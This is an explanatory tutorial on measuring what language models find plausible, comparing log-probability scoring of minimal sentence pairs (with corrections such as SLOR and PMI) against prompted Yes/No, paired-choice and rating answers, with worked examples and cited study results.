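# Measuring what a language model finds plausible: log-probabilities and forced answers

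## Plausibility judgments and two ways to get them from a model

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, and the models learn both the language and regularities about the world, such as that doctors treat patients and archers release arrows. Researchers often test this knowledge with plausibility judgments, which are assessments of how well the event in a sentence fits what usually happens. They can get these judgments from a model in two ways, by reading the probabilities it assigns to words or by asking it a question and restricting the reply to a few options such as Yes and No.

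"The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview" form one of 395 sentence pairs that Vassallo and colleagues published in 2018. Hu and Levy (2023) used the pairs in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, the study that made the contrast between the two measures explicit. For the first measure, a researcher gives the model the unfinished sentence "The archer released the" and looks up the probability of each ending, without asking the model a question. If the model gave "arrow" a probability of 0.2 and "interview" 0.00001 (invented figures), it would favour the plausible ending by a factor of 20,000.

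For the second measure, the researcher gives the model one of the full sentences, adds a question such as "Is this sentence plausible?", and checks whether Yes or No is the more probable reply. Suppose Yes is more probable for both the arrow sentence and the interview sentence. This result suggests that the model has not learned what archers release, although the first measure indicates that it has.

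### Tokens, probabilities and logarithms

Models work on tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) gives the example of "probability" split into "prob" and "ability". Given the tokens so far, called the context, the model produces a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1. In an example from the textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and the next token is "all" with probability 0.44 or "the" with probability 0.33. To generate text, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

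The probability of a whole sentence follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each token given the tokens before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Multiplying many small numbers soon gives unmanageably tiny ones, so researchers take logarithms (natural ones throughout), and the product becomes a sum:

log P(w₁, …, wₙ) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

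The log-probability of a token, word or sentence is the logarithm of its probability given what precedes it. For a word of several tokens, it is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A sentence's probability, computed from the same sum over all its tokens, is called its string probability. Surprisal is the log-probability with the sign flipped, so unexpected words have high surprisal. In the invented example, "arrow" has a log-probability of −1.61 and a surprisal of 1.61, while "interview" has a surprisal of 11.51.

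The two archer sentences share their first four words, so the terms for those words cancel when one sum is subtracted from the other. This leaves the difference at the target word, the word that makes the sentence plausible or implausible. Here the difference is 9.90, plus a small contribution if the researcher also scores the full stop. Comparing target words therefore gives nearly the same result as comparing whole sentences when the target word comes last, but the results can differ when more words follow it.

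The cancelling also explains why nearly all of this work uses minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) point out in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* that log-probabilities also respond to sentence length, word frequency and how the tokeniser splits the text. A long, sensible sentence can easily have a lower probability than a short, absurd one. Pairing removes most of these effects, but "arrow" and "interview" may not be equally common. Pairs that swap the roles, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", control for this better because both sentences contain exactly the same words.

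Developers train a base model only to predict text. They make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, so that it follows requests and answers questions. A base model handles a question as text to continue, so it may produce something other than an answer.

A restricted answer also comes from next-token probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's sentiment example, the context is 'The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is:', and one compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Both measures therefore use the same model's next-token probabilities and differ only in the text the model is given. This lets us record the answer margin as well as the winning answer. The margin is the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. If Yes has probability 0.6 and No 0.3 after the arrow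 sentence, the margin is 0.69. If Yes has 0.5 and No 0.4 after the interview sentence, it is 0.22. The model answers Yes both times, but the margins still rank the two sentences correctly.

### Plausible, possible, grammatical, acceptable

"The actor won the award" is plausible. "The actor won the battle" is less plausible but still possible, while "The laptop bought the teacher" describes something impossible. These examples come from the materials of Kauf and colleagues, who separate unlikely sentences from impossible ones. The example of an archer releasing an interview is unlikely rather than impossible, because an archer who also works as a journalist could release one.

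Many studies call both unlikely and impossible events "implausible". *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) also lists plausibility, sensibility, typicality, combinability and canonicality as names that earlier researchers gave to much the same idea. The paper compares "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible, with the same sentence ending in "the brake", which is impossible but includes a word related to cars. On pairs like this, every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. A good score on plausible against implausible sentences therefore doesn't guarantee that a model separates the possible from the impossible.

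People can make even finer distinctions. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 phrases with graded endings. "Baking a cake inside" continues with an oven (probable), an airfryer (improbable), a freezer (impossible) or a sigh (inconceivable, since no imaginable world would allow it). A fifth ending, "grasp", breaks the grammar and was used only to test models. A group of 149 participants sorted the other four kinds consistently. Yet when people rated how likely each event was, from 0 to 100, impossible and inconceivable events both received ratings near zero, with no statistical difference between them. Something besides likelihood must separate the two, and one candidate is how easy they are to imagine. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), a study of models' internal representations, reports that the direction in those representations from impossible to inconceivable events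 correlates with people's ratings of how easy a sentence is to imagine.

Grammaticality is a different property. Chomsky's 1957 sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but nonsensical, while "Every child have studied" is ungrammatical but describes an ordinary state of affairs. Schütze and Sprouse argue in *Judgment Data* that speakers have no conscious access to their grammar and can only report how good or bad a sentence sounds, which is what linguists mean by acceptability. Most readers reject "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit escaped" even though it follows the rules of English. Implausible content can also lower acceptability, so the four notions overlap in practice even where their definitions do not.

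Much of the evidence on how to question language models concerns grammar, and it carries over to plausibility only by analogy. The reason is clearest in a framework from Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* They treat a string s as the product of a message m, which the speaker wants to convey, and a variable g, which records whether the speaker put the message into words grammatically (1) or made an error (0):

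P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all messages m and both values of g

In a good grammatical minimal pair, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", both strings point to the same message. P(m) is then roughly equal on the two sides, and the difference in string probability reflects the error. A plausibility pair reverses this. Both archer sentences are grammatical, each has its own message, and if errors are rare the difference comes down to

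log P(s₁) − log P(s₂) ≈ log P(m₁) − log P(m₂)

Researchers who study grammar therefore try to hold a message's plausibility constant, while those who study plausibility want to measure it. A model could reliably penalise agreement errors and still rank messages badly by plausibility, or the reverse. Grammar and plausibility can also favour different sentences in the same comparison. GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, assigned a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth rarely mention several moons.

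P(m) is the probability that someone expresses a message, which differs from the probability that the event it describes occurs. For example, "Cordelia went to the store" is less probable than "He went to the store" but no less plausible. People also tend to write about what is new or unusual and leave the obvious unsaid, which is called reporting bias. String probability is therefore at best an indirect measure of plausibility, and researchers have to check whether it is good enough by comparing it with people's judgments.

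### How people make the judgment

The usual human benchmark is each sentence's average rating from participants on a scale from 1 to 7, but the wording of the question varies. For the set that includes the nanny and the boy, participants rated how plausible each sentence was, meaning how likely it was to occur in the real world. For the set that includes the archer, they answered questions of the form "How common is it for an actor to win an award?" Kauf and colleagues report that the sentence meant to be plausible had the higher average in 95% of the pairs where two people swap roles, in 99% of the archer set, and in every pair where one sentence describes an impossible event.

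Other studies ask for a binary judgment on one sentence, for example whether it makes sense, or for a choice between two sentences. Schütze and Sprouse compare judgment formats for acceptability, but their points concern the formats and should hold for plausibility too. Choosing between two sentences is the most sensitive way to detect a difference. However, it shows the size of the difference only indirectly, through the share of people who choose each sentence, and it doesn't show whether both sentences are good or both terrible. A Yes/No judgment puts a single sentence in a category, but people may draw the line between categories differently. Ratings measure the size of a difference if the steps on the scale are even, though some people use only part of the scale. *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (Langsford, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) compared several such tasks on the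 same sentences and found that ratings were among the most stable and needed fewer participants than most of the alternatives.

### Three kinds of forced answer

Each human format has a counterpart for models, and the names cause confusion. In linguistics, "forced choice" ordinarily means choosing between two or more sentences. In psychophysics, Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, likewise distinguish forced-choice designs from yes-no designs, in which participants classify stimuli one at a time. Work on language models mostly keeps this distinction. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, uses "forced choice" for a prompt that shows two sentences and "yes/no" for a prompt that shows one. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), on what listeners infer beyond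 the literal words, runs the two formats as separate experiments.

Usage varies, however. Kauf and colleagues' "Sentence Choice II" prompt presents only one sentence and requires a Yes or No answer. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) uses "forced-choice" for a comparison of the log-probabilities of two completions, without asking the model a question.

A forced answer is any reply restricted to a fixed set of options, such as Yes/No or A/B. The three kinds of forced answer are shown here beside the direct measure.

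| Measure | What the model receives | What the researcher reads |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | "The archer released the" | The log-probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" |
| Yes/No prompt | One full sentence and the question whether it is plausible | Yes or No |
| Paired-choice prompt | Both sentences, labelled, and the question which is more plausible | 1 or 2, or A or B |
| Rating prompt | One full sentence and a scale with its ends defined | A number, usually from 1 to 7 |

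Hu and Levy call the replies to such prompts metalinguistic judgments. These are the model's answers to a question about a sentence, not its probability of producing that sentence.

### Two questions about the two measures

Experiments can show which measure tracks human judgment better, at least for a given model and set of sentences. The experimenter applies both measures to the same model, using items that people have rated, and counts how often each measure agrees with the ratings.

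It is harder to say what a disagreement shows about the model's knowledge. The model that strongly prefers "arrow" but answers Yes to both archer sentences may have the knowledge and have trouble with the question. In the dispute over grammaticality judgments, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues argue that a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" could know just as much about sentence structure and be unable to answer. The same applies to "plausible". Alternatively, the preference for "arrow" may reflect little more than which words tend to appear near "archer" in ordinary text, in which case the log-probability overstates what the model knows. The example of the parking ticket from the brake gives this explanation some support. Pasternak suggests a third possibility, that the measures tap separate abilities, loosely comparable to producing and understanding language, and that neither is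 the true one. A close match with human ratings would not show which explanation is right, because a score can agree with people for the wrong reasons.

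## Scoring sentences and target words by log-probability

To score a pair of sentences by log-probability, a researcher runs the model once over each sentence without generating any text. Each run produces a next-token distribution at every position, and the researcher records the log-probability of the token that actually comes next in the sentence. The researcher then decides which of these log-probabilities to add up.

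### The procedure

1. Choose the region to score, usually the target word or the whole sentence.
2. Supply the context, meaning everything that precedes the region, including any earlier sentences. The first word of a text has nothing before it, so researchers usually put the model's start-of-text marker there.
3. Add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the region, including every piece of a split word.
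4. Do the same for the other sentence and subtract. The model gets the pair right if the plausible sentence has the higher total, and its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right. Guessing would give 50%.

Suppose the two sentences are "The archer released the arrow on Tuesday" and "The archer released the interview on Tuesday", and the tokeniser splits "interview" into "inter" and "view". The shared opening words cancel as before, so the table starts at the target word. All the numbers are invented.

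| Token | Probability, arrow sentence | Log-probability | Probability, interview sentence | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "arrow" / "inter" | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.00002 | −10.82 |
| "view" | | | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| "on" | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| "Tuesday" | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| full stop | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| Total | | −10.35 | | −16.63 |

At the target word, "arrow" is again ahead by 9.90, but over the whole sentence the difference is only 6.28. The model gets the pair right either way, but the later words reduce the margin by more than a third because "on Tuesday" is more likely after an interview's release than after an arrow's.

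It is important to add the log-probabilities of a split word's pieces. Averaging them would give "interview" a score of −5.76 and shrink the difference at the target word to 4.15, only because the tokeniser split the word in two.

There is a subtler problem with word boundaries. Many tokenisers, including those of the GPT models, Pythia and Mistral, mark where a word begins but not where it ends. The probability of the token "arrow" therefore includes the cases in which the text goes on to say "arrowhead". Pimentel and Meister derive a correction. Let B(x) be the total probability, after the text x, of all tokens that start a new word or end the text. Then

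P(word | context) = P(the word's tokens | context) × B(context + word) / B(context)

In a pair with a shared context, B(context) is the same on both sides and cancels, but B(context + word) does not. Also scoring the next word or the full stop largely avoids the problem, because that token marks the end of the target word. Many earlier studies of human reading omitted the correction. When Pimentel and Meister repeated two analyses with it, the measured quantities changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions stayed the same. Standard scoring also ignores the small probability that a model gives to unusual ways of splitting the same word into tokens.

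### Target word or whole sentence

The worked example follows a general pattern. Let c be the shared context, t₁ and t₂ the two target words, and r the rest of the sentence. Then

log P(s₁) − log P(s₂) = [log P(t₁ | c) − log P(t₂ | c)] + [log P(r | c, t₁) − log P(r | c, t₂)]

The first bracket compares the target words and equals 9.90 in the example. The second is the contribution of the later words, −3.62. The two can have opposite signs, and if the second is then larger in magnitude, the whole-sentence score reverses the result of the target-word comparison.

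Kauf and colleagues measured both scores in an experiment on plausibility in context. They used 100 items, each in three conditions, from a 2019 study of human comprehension by Jouravlev and colleagues.

| Condition | Context sentence | Target sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The kids were looking at a canary in the pet store. | The bird had a little beak and a bright yellow tail. |
| Anomalous | Anna was definitely a very cute child. | The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail. |
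| Critical | The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween. | The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail. |

The target word is "beak". The anomalous and critical conditions have the same target sentence, and only the Halloween context makes it sensible. Kauf and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters, and defined three metrics:

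- General plausibility: without any context sentence, the control version scores higher than the version about the girl.
- Context-dependent plausibility: the version about the girl scores higher after the Halloween context than it does alone.
- Context sensitivity: the version about the girl scores higher after the Halloween context than after the one about Anna.

The researchers computed each metric twice, once from the log-probability of "beak" and once from that of the whole target sentence. These are the ranges across the six models.

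| Metric | Target word | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| General plausibility | 0.90–0.98 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Context-dependent plausibility | 0.93–0.95 | 0.92–1.00 |
| Context sensitivity | 0.90–0.99 | 0.76–0.84 |

The two scores differ only on context sensitivity. Kauf and colleagues attribute the drop to the words that follow the unexpected one. When the text has been about Anna, "beak" is very unexpected and its log-probability is low. But "beak" then becomes part of the context for later words, so a bright yellow tail is no longer strange. In some cases the later words were even more probable after the anomalous context than after the Halloween one, which offset part of the difference at "beak". The researchers call this re-balancing.

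Whole-sentence scores do very well on context-dependent plausibility, where four of the six models reach 1.00. This test compares the target sentence with and without a context, and a preceding sentence about a girl and a canary probably makes almost every word of the target easier to predict. Context sensitivity is the harder test because both sides have a context. Even so, the Halloween sentence contains the word "canary" and the one about Anna doesn't, so a model that had only learned that canaries and beaks occur together could pass. The high word scores show that context changes the prediction in the right direction, but not that the model has inferred that the girl is wearing a costume.

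In the same experiment, Kauf and colleagues compared the models with people, who had judged whether each target sentence made sense with or without the context. They put both sets of responses on a common scale and computed a similarity score, where 1 means identical patterns. For the target word, the similarity was 0.40 to 0.51 when the model and the people both had the context or both lacked it, and 0.30 to 0.40 when only one of them had it. So the models' scores tracked the effect of context on people's judgments, though the match on individual items was moderate.

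For pairs that differ in one word, it is better to score the target word than the whole sentence, though the whole-sentence score is a useful check. The same run of the model produces both scores. Role swaps, such as the pair about the nanny and the boy, first differ at the second word and have no single target word, so the researcher has to add up the log-probabilities across the whole sentence.

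### Length and word frequency

Length and word frequency can have very large effects on the scores of unpaired sentences. *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* (Lau, Clark and Lappin, 2016) describes these problems for acceptability, but they are general. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but the second is much less probable because "yak" is a much rarer word. One of the paper's test sentences occurs once in the British National Corpus, which has almost 5 million sentences. People gave it an average rating of 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 4, although its probability must be far below one in 5 million.

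A probability cut-off cannot separate good sentences from bad ones, because any threshold above zero excludes an unlimited number of good sentences. The probabilities of all possible sentences add up to 1, so at most 1/ε sentences can have a probability above a threshold ε. For example, at most 100 sentences can have a probability above 0.01.

The simplest correction is to divide by the number of tokens, n, which gives the mean log-probability:

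mean log-probability(s) = log P(s) / n

Lau and colleagues obtained better results with a formula that Pauls and Klein had introduced in 2012 for another task, the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR. It also subtracts the log-probability the sentence would have if each word appeared at its overall frequency, regardless of context:

SLOR(s) = [log P(s) − log Pᵤ(s)] / n

Here Pᵤ(s) is the product of the words' frequencies in a large body of text. Hu and colleagues show that SLOR is the average pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and the words before it. PMI is the logarithm of how many times more probable a word is in its context than in general:

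PMI(w, context) = log P(w | context) − log P(w)

In the archer example, suppose "interview" is five times as common as "arrow", with frequencies of 0.00005 and 0.00001. The PMI of "arrow" is then 9.90 and that of "interview" is −1.61, so the difference between the two words grows from 9.90 in log-probability to 11.51 in PMI. The increase of 1.61 is log 5, the advantage "interview" had from being more common.

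Such corrections can bring a model's scores closer to human judgments. Lau and colleagues collected acceptability ratings for 2,500 sentences, many of which contained errors from machine translation into another language and back. For a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model, the correlation with average ratings was 0.32 for the raw log-probability, 0.39 for the mean and 0.53 for SLOR. For comparison, a single person's ratings correlated at about 0.7 with the average of everyone else's. *Can Syntactic Log-Odds Ratio Predict Acceptability and Satiation?* (Lu, Merchan and colleagues, 2024) found that SLOR computed with GPT-2 Small explained 30% of the variation in acceptability ratings.

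Part of the trouble may be that SLOR corrects every model by the same amount. *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2025) instead uses human ratings to estimate how strongly to correct each model for length and frequency. This method predicted acceptability better than SLOR for two families of models. The paper also found that length and frequency affected larger models less. This fits with *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), which reports that a penalty for length alone worked better than SLOR for more recent models. SLOR, which worked best on models from 2016, may therefore overcorrect newer ones. These results all concern acceptability, and a correction that suits acceptability could still be wrong for plausibility.

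Adjusting the scores doesn't make up for the lack of minimal pairs, either. Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five datasets and scored them with GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B, using raw log-probability, mean log-probability, SLOR and two other transformations. With every method, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, although the same models were right on about 80% of minimal pairs. The mean and SLOR did best, so adjusting for length helped somewhat.

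With a good minimal pair, most of this is unnecessary. If two sentences contain exactly the same words, as in a role swap, then n and Pᵤ are equal and

SLOR(s₁) − SLOR(s₂) = [log P(s₁) − log P(s₂)] / n

The correction changes the size of the difference but never its sign. If the sentences differ in one word and both words have the same number of tokens, length doesn't affect the comparison, but word frequency still can. The researcher can choose target words of similar frequency or subtract the log-frequencies, as in the PMI example.

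Another solution is to keep the target word the same and change the words before it. Kauf and colleagues cite a pair from a 2010 study of human comprehension, "The mechanic was checking the brakes" and "The journalist was checking the brakes". If the researcher scores only "brakes", the word's frequency, length and tokenisation are identical in both sentences. A whole-sentence score loses this advantage because it also includes the probabilities of "mechanic" and "journalist".

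### Several wordings for one meaning

A plausible event can also score badly because there are many ways to describe it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem for multiple-choice questions, when researchers usually scored GPT-2 and GPT-3 by the probability of each option. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model may well give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is also right but isn't on the list. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" can score higher. The paper calls this surface form competition because different wordings (surface forms) of one idea share a fixed amount of probability.

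Their remedy is a version of PMI. Instead of a word's overall frequency, they subtract the option's log-probability after a short, neutral text from the same kind of task:

domain-conditional PMI = log P(option | question) − log P(option | neutral text)

In the COPA test, the model has to pick the likelier cause or effect of an event. For "The bar closed because", the options are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM", and the neutral text for domain-conditional PMI is "because". The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, chose correctly 85.2% of the time by raw probability, 82.8% by mean log-probability and 89.2% by domain-conditional PMI.

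To test whether competition was responsible, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the items. They gave the model "It was 3 AM so" or "It was crowded so" and scored "the bar closed" after each. Because the scored words were the same, the options no longer competed. In the original order, changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to about −20, although the two mean nearly the same. In the reversed order, the log-probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 with either time.

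Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition was the main reason raw probability did worse. Their accuracy figures support this less clearly than the example. If competition had been lowering raw probability's accuracy, reversing the items should have raised it. Reversal raised accuracy for four of the eight model sizes, made no difference for one and lowered it for three, including the largest (from 85.2% to 83.6%). The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

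Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, show that competition can change the outcome only when the probability left over for other strings is at least as large as the gap between the top two options. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, all other strings share the remaining 0.10. Even if every one of them were another way of saying "puddle", its total would reach only 0.45, still below "whirlpool bath". When instruction-tuned models saw the options and two worked examples in the prompt, competition could have changed the outcome in at most 5% of cases. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that the PMI correction helped when the prompt didn't list the options, but generally reduced accuracy for models that benefited from seeing them.

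The limit is less useful for a target word in an open sentence. After "The archer released the", the invented probabilities were 0.2 for "arrow" and 0.00001 for "interview", which leaves almost 0.8 for other words. The formula therefore can't rule out that competition changed the result. It is very unlikely, though, because other words for an interview would need a combined probability of about 0.2 after an opening about an archer.

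For plausibility, the PMI correction has a cost of its own, because it may remove some of what the researcher wants to measure. Take "The chef ate the soup" and "The chef ate the ladle", with "Someone ate the" as the neutral text. Suppose "soup" has a probability of 0.02 after both beginnings, while "ladle" rises from 0.000001 after "Someone ate the" to 0.000003 after "The chef ate the", because chefs and ladles tend to occur in the same texts. Raw probability strongly favours the soup. The correction gives "soup" a score of 0 and "ladle" a score of 1.10, and so favours the ladle. It has subtracted the fact that nobody eats ladles and kept the association between ladles and chefs. (These numbers are invented too.)

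Domain-conditional PMI similarly lowered accuracy in Holtzman and colleagues' results on HellaSwag, a test in which many of the wrong endings are strange in themselves. The largest GPT-3 model scored 57.6% by raw probability, 77.2% by mean log-probability and 53.5% by domain-conditional PMI. A researcher who uses this correction on plausibility pairs should therefore report the uncorrected scores as well.

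None of these formulas removes reporting bias. Writers may mention that a banana is green because that is noteworthy, but leave out the colour of a yellow one. This makes "yellow" too improbable before "banana" in particular, so subtracting the word's overall frequency can't correct for it. A minimal pair can't correct for it either if writers mention one of the two events more readily than the other.

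### Related words and impossible events

The invented ladle shows how an association between words can be mistaken for plausibility. Michaelov and colleagues tested this by varying three properties of a sentence's last important word: whether it made the event possible, whether the event was typical, and whether the word was related to the rest of the sentence. One of their English items begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends with "doctor" (possible, typical and related), "patient" (possible, atypical and related), "guest" (possible, atypical and unrelated), "medication" (impossible and related) or "stamp" (impossible and unrelated). The impossible endings all give an inanimate thing a role that only a living being can have.

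Each comparison used 154 English sentence pairs and 57 Mandarin ones, all from earlier experiments on human comprehension. Michaelov and colleagues used only base models, from ten families, and compared the probabilities of whole sentences. They added a full stop to each sentence so that the model couldn't treat the last word as the start of a longer phrase, such as "medication researcher". The table gives the share of English pairs in which the possible sentence had the higher probability.

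| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama 3.1 8B | Range over all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| doctor | medication | 0.98 | 0.86–0.98 |
| patient | stamp | 0.97 | 0.87–0.99 |
| patient | medication | 0.79 | 0.69–0.79 |
| guest | stamp | 0.79 | 0.68–0.85 |
| guest | medication | 0.31 | 0.17–0.43 |

Llama 3.1 8B scores almost perfectly when the possible event is also the typical one. On the hardest comparison, it gives the impossible sentence the higher probability in 69% of pairs. That is far more errors than guessing would produce, so relatedness is biasing the scores toward the impossible sentence. In Mandarin, the models' accuracy on the equivalent comparison ranged from 22% to 50%.

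A statistical analysis of the individual English pairs confirmed that relatedness and typicality each affected the result when the other was held constant. Word frequency also had an effect, and adding it improved the analysis more than adding either relatedness or typicality. So some of the errors may come from the impossible word being more common, a problem that frequency matching is meant to prevent.

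Larger models and longer training didn't help on the hardest comparison, "guest" against "medication". Michaelov and colleagues followed ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. Accuracy on the other comparisons generally rose with training, and the larger models finished ahead. Accuracy on the hardest one never rose above chance, and the larger models tended to get worse as training went on. It also fell from about 0.40 to below 0.20 between generations of Google's Gemma models. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, so much larger models may behave differently.

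The psychologists who wrote the English sentences tried to avoid "impossible" sentences that make sense when read figuratively, and their participants rated the impossible sentences as significantly less plausible than the possible ones. The items cover only impossible events that involve an inanimate agent, but events can be impossible for other reasons.

Anyone building a plausibility test should choose the implausible words carefully. "Interview" has little to do with archery, so a model can assign it a low probability for that reason alone. "The archer released the target" is also odd, but "target" is related to archery, so a model that still assigns "arrow" a higher probability has passed a harder test. Researchers can measure relatedness in advance, as was done for the English items, and match it across each pair.

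### Chat templates

Developers train instruction-tuned models on conversations formatted with a chat template, which inserts special markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Applying the template to a test sentence changes the context and therefore the sentence's probability. The score for the archer sentence becomes the probability that a user would write it or that the assistant would reply with it, depending on whose turn it is placed in, rather than its probability in ordinary text. An assistant rarely opens a reply with "The archer", for example, so the sentence's total score may fall sharply in the assistant's turn. When two sentences share this opening, the drop is the same for both and cancels when their scores are compared, but the template can also change the probabilities at the target word.

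Without a template, an instruction-tuned model receives plain text, unlike the conversations in the last part of its training. The advantage is that a base model can receive exactly the same input. Kauf and colleagues condition each token only on the words before it, so their comparison of base and instruction-tuned models doesn't depend on a template. They still found some differences, such as on role swaps, where the accuracy of Mistral's log-probabilities was 0.82 for the base model and 0.73 for the instruction-tuned one. Both sentences of a pair need the same format, with or without a template, and the published method should include the exact text. A common mistake is to add a start-of-text marker to a template that already contains one.

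### Which probabilities a researcher can read

These methods all require the model's probabilities for text that the researcher supplies. With an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its parameters, the researcher can run the model and read the full next-token distribution at every position.

Commercial interfaces offer much less. Those that return log-probabilities usually give them only for the tokens the model generates and a short list of the most probable alternatives. OpenAI returns at most 20 alternatives per token. A researcher could send "The archer released the" and find "arrow" on the list, but a word with a probability of 0.00001 would almost certainly be missing, so the researcher couldn't compare the two.

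Many recent models also generate reasoning before they answer, and for these even the short list may be unavailable. Users in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, say the company has not provided log-probabilities for its reasoning models since o1-preview, released in 2024. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message to the same effect. But in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread from January 2026, a developer reports getting log-probabilities from both models after switching off their reasoning. The list came back empty when the developer also required replies in a fixed data format.

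These are users' reports about particular models, and the rules can change with each release. OpenAI's reference page, which uses the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in its example, says that the available settings differ between models, especially the newer reasoning models. Researchers need to check what a model returns before they design a study around it. If it returns only a short list of the most probable tokens, they can't score any target word they choose, but they may still be able to compare Yes with No, since both are likely to be on the list if the question is suitable. If it returns no probabilities, they have only the answer.

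## Asking the model and reading its answer

A researcher who asks a model how plausible something is has to choose a question, a way to read the reply and a rule for scoring it. Each choice can change the result for the same model.

### The prompts

These are full prompts of each type for the archer pair. They are the grammar prompts from Hu and Levy and from *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025), adapted to plausibility.

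- Yes/No: "Is the event in this sentence plausible? The archer released the arrow. Respond with Yes or No. My answer is"
- Paired choice: "Which of these sentences describes the more plausible event? 1: The archer released the arrow. 2: The archer released the interview. Respond with 1 or 2. My answer is"
- Rating: "How plausible is the event in this sentence, from 1 (completely implausible) to 7 (completely plausible)? The archer released the arrow. Respond with one number. My answer is"

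The Yes/No and rating prompts need one run per sentence, and the paired-choice prompt needs two runs per pair, one for each order of the sentences. For a base model, the prompt ends with "My answer is". For an instruction-tuned model, the question goes in the user's turn and the assistant's turn starts with "My answer is", which the model then continues.

For the archer set, Hu and Levy asked the model which word was more likely to come next, "arrow" or "interview", and compared the probabilities of those two words as the answer, without using labels. The drawback is that the answers then differ in frequency and number of tokens, as target words do. Labels such as 1 and 2 largely avoid this, but the model has to match each label to its sentence.

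### Reading the reply

The researcher can let the model write freely and then code the reply as Yes, No or neither. This is easy if the reply is "Yes", but harder if it begins by explaining that some archers are also journalists. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of coding replies to multiple-choice opinion questions. Simple text matching coded 55% of the replies correctly, while a model trained on 1,000 hand-labelled replies reached 99%. The coding scheme also needs categories for refusals and answers such as "I don't know".

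Alternatively, software can block every token except the allowed answers. Ide, Nishida and colleagues did this for the A/B prompts in *How to Make the Most of LLMs’ Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* because many unrestricted replies broke the required format. Restriction guarantees a usable answer but hides cases where the model would have written something else.

The third option is to read the probabilities of the answer tokens without generating any text. Researchers often rescale them so that the two answers add up to 1, which gives the same information as the answer margin:

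P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)] = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

The invented probabilities from the first section show what each method keeps.

| Sentence | P(Yes) | P(No) | Most probable answer | Answer margin | Rescaled P(Yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The archer released the arrow | 0.6 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| The archer released the interview | 0.5 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.22 | 0.56 |

The text depends only on whether the margin is above zero, so it doesn't show the difference between the rows. A researcher who sees only text could recover some of that difference by sampling many restricted replies, since about 67% would be Yes for the arrow and 56% for the interview.

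Before relying on a margin, the researcher should add up the probabilities of all the forms that count as the same answer, because "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front are usually different tokens. The researcher should also check the combined probability of Yes and No. It is 0.9 in the table, but if it were 0.01, the margin would compare two replies that the model almost never gives.

### Scoring Yes/No answers

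The simplest rule scores each sentence separately. The model is right if Yes is more probable than No for a plausible sentence, or if No is more probable than Yes for an implausible one. Hu and Levy report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on good sentences and the accuracy on bad ones. Under a stricter rule, the model gets credit for a pair of sentences only when both answers are right.

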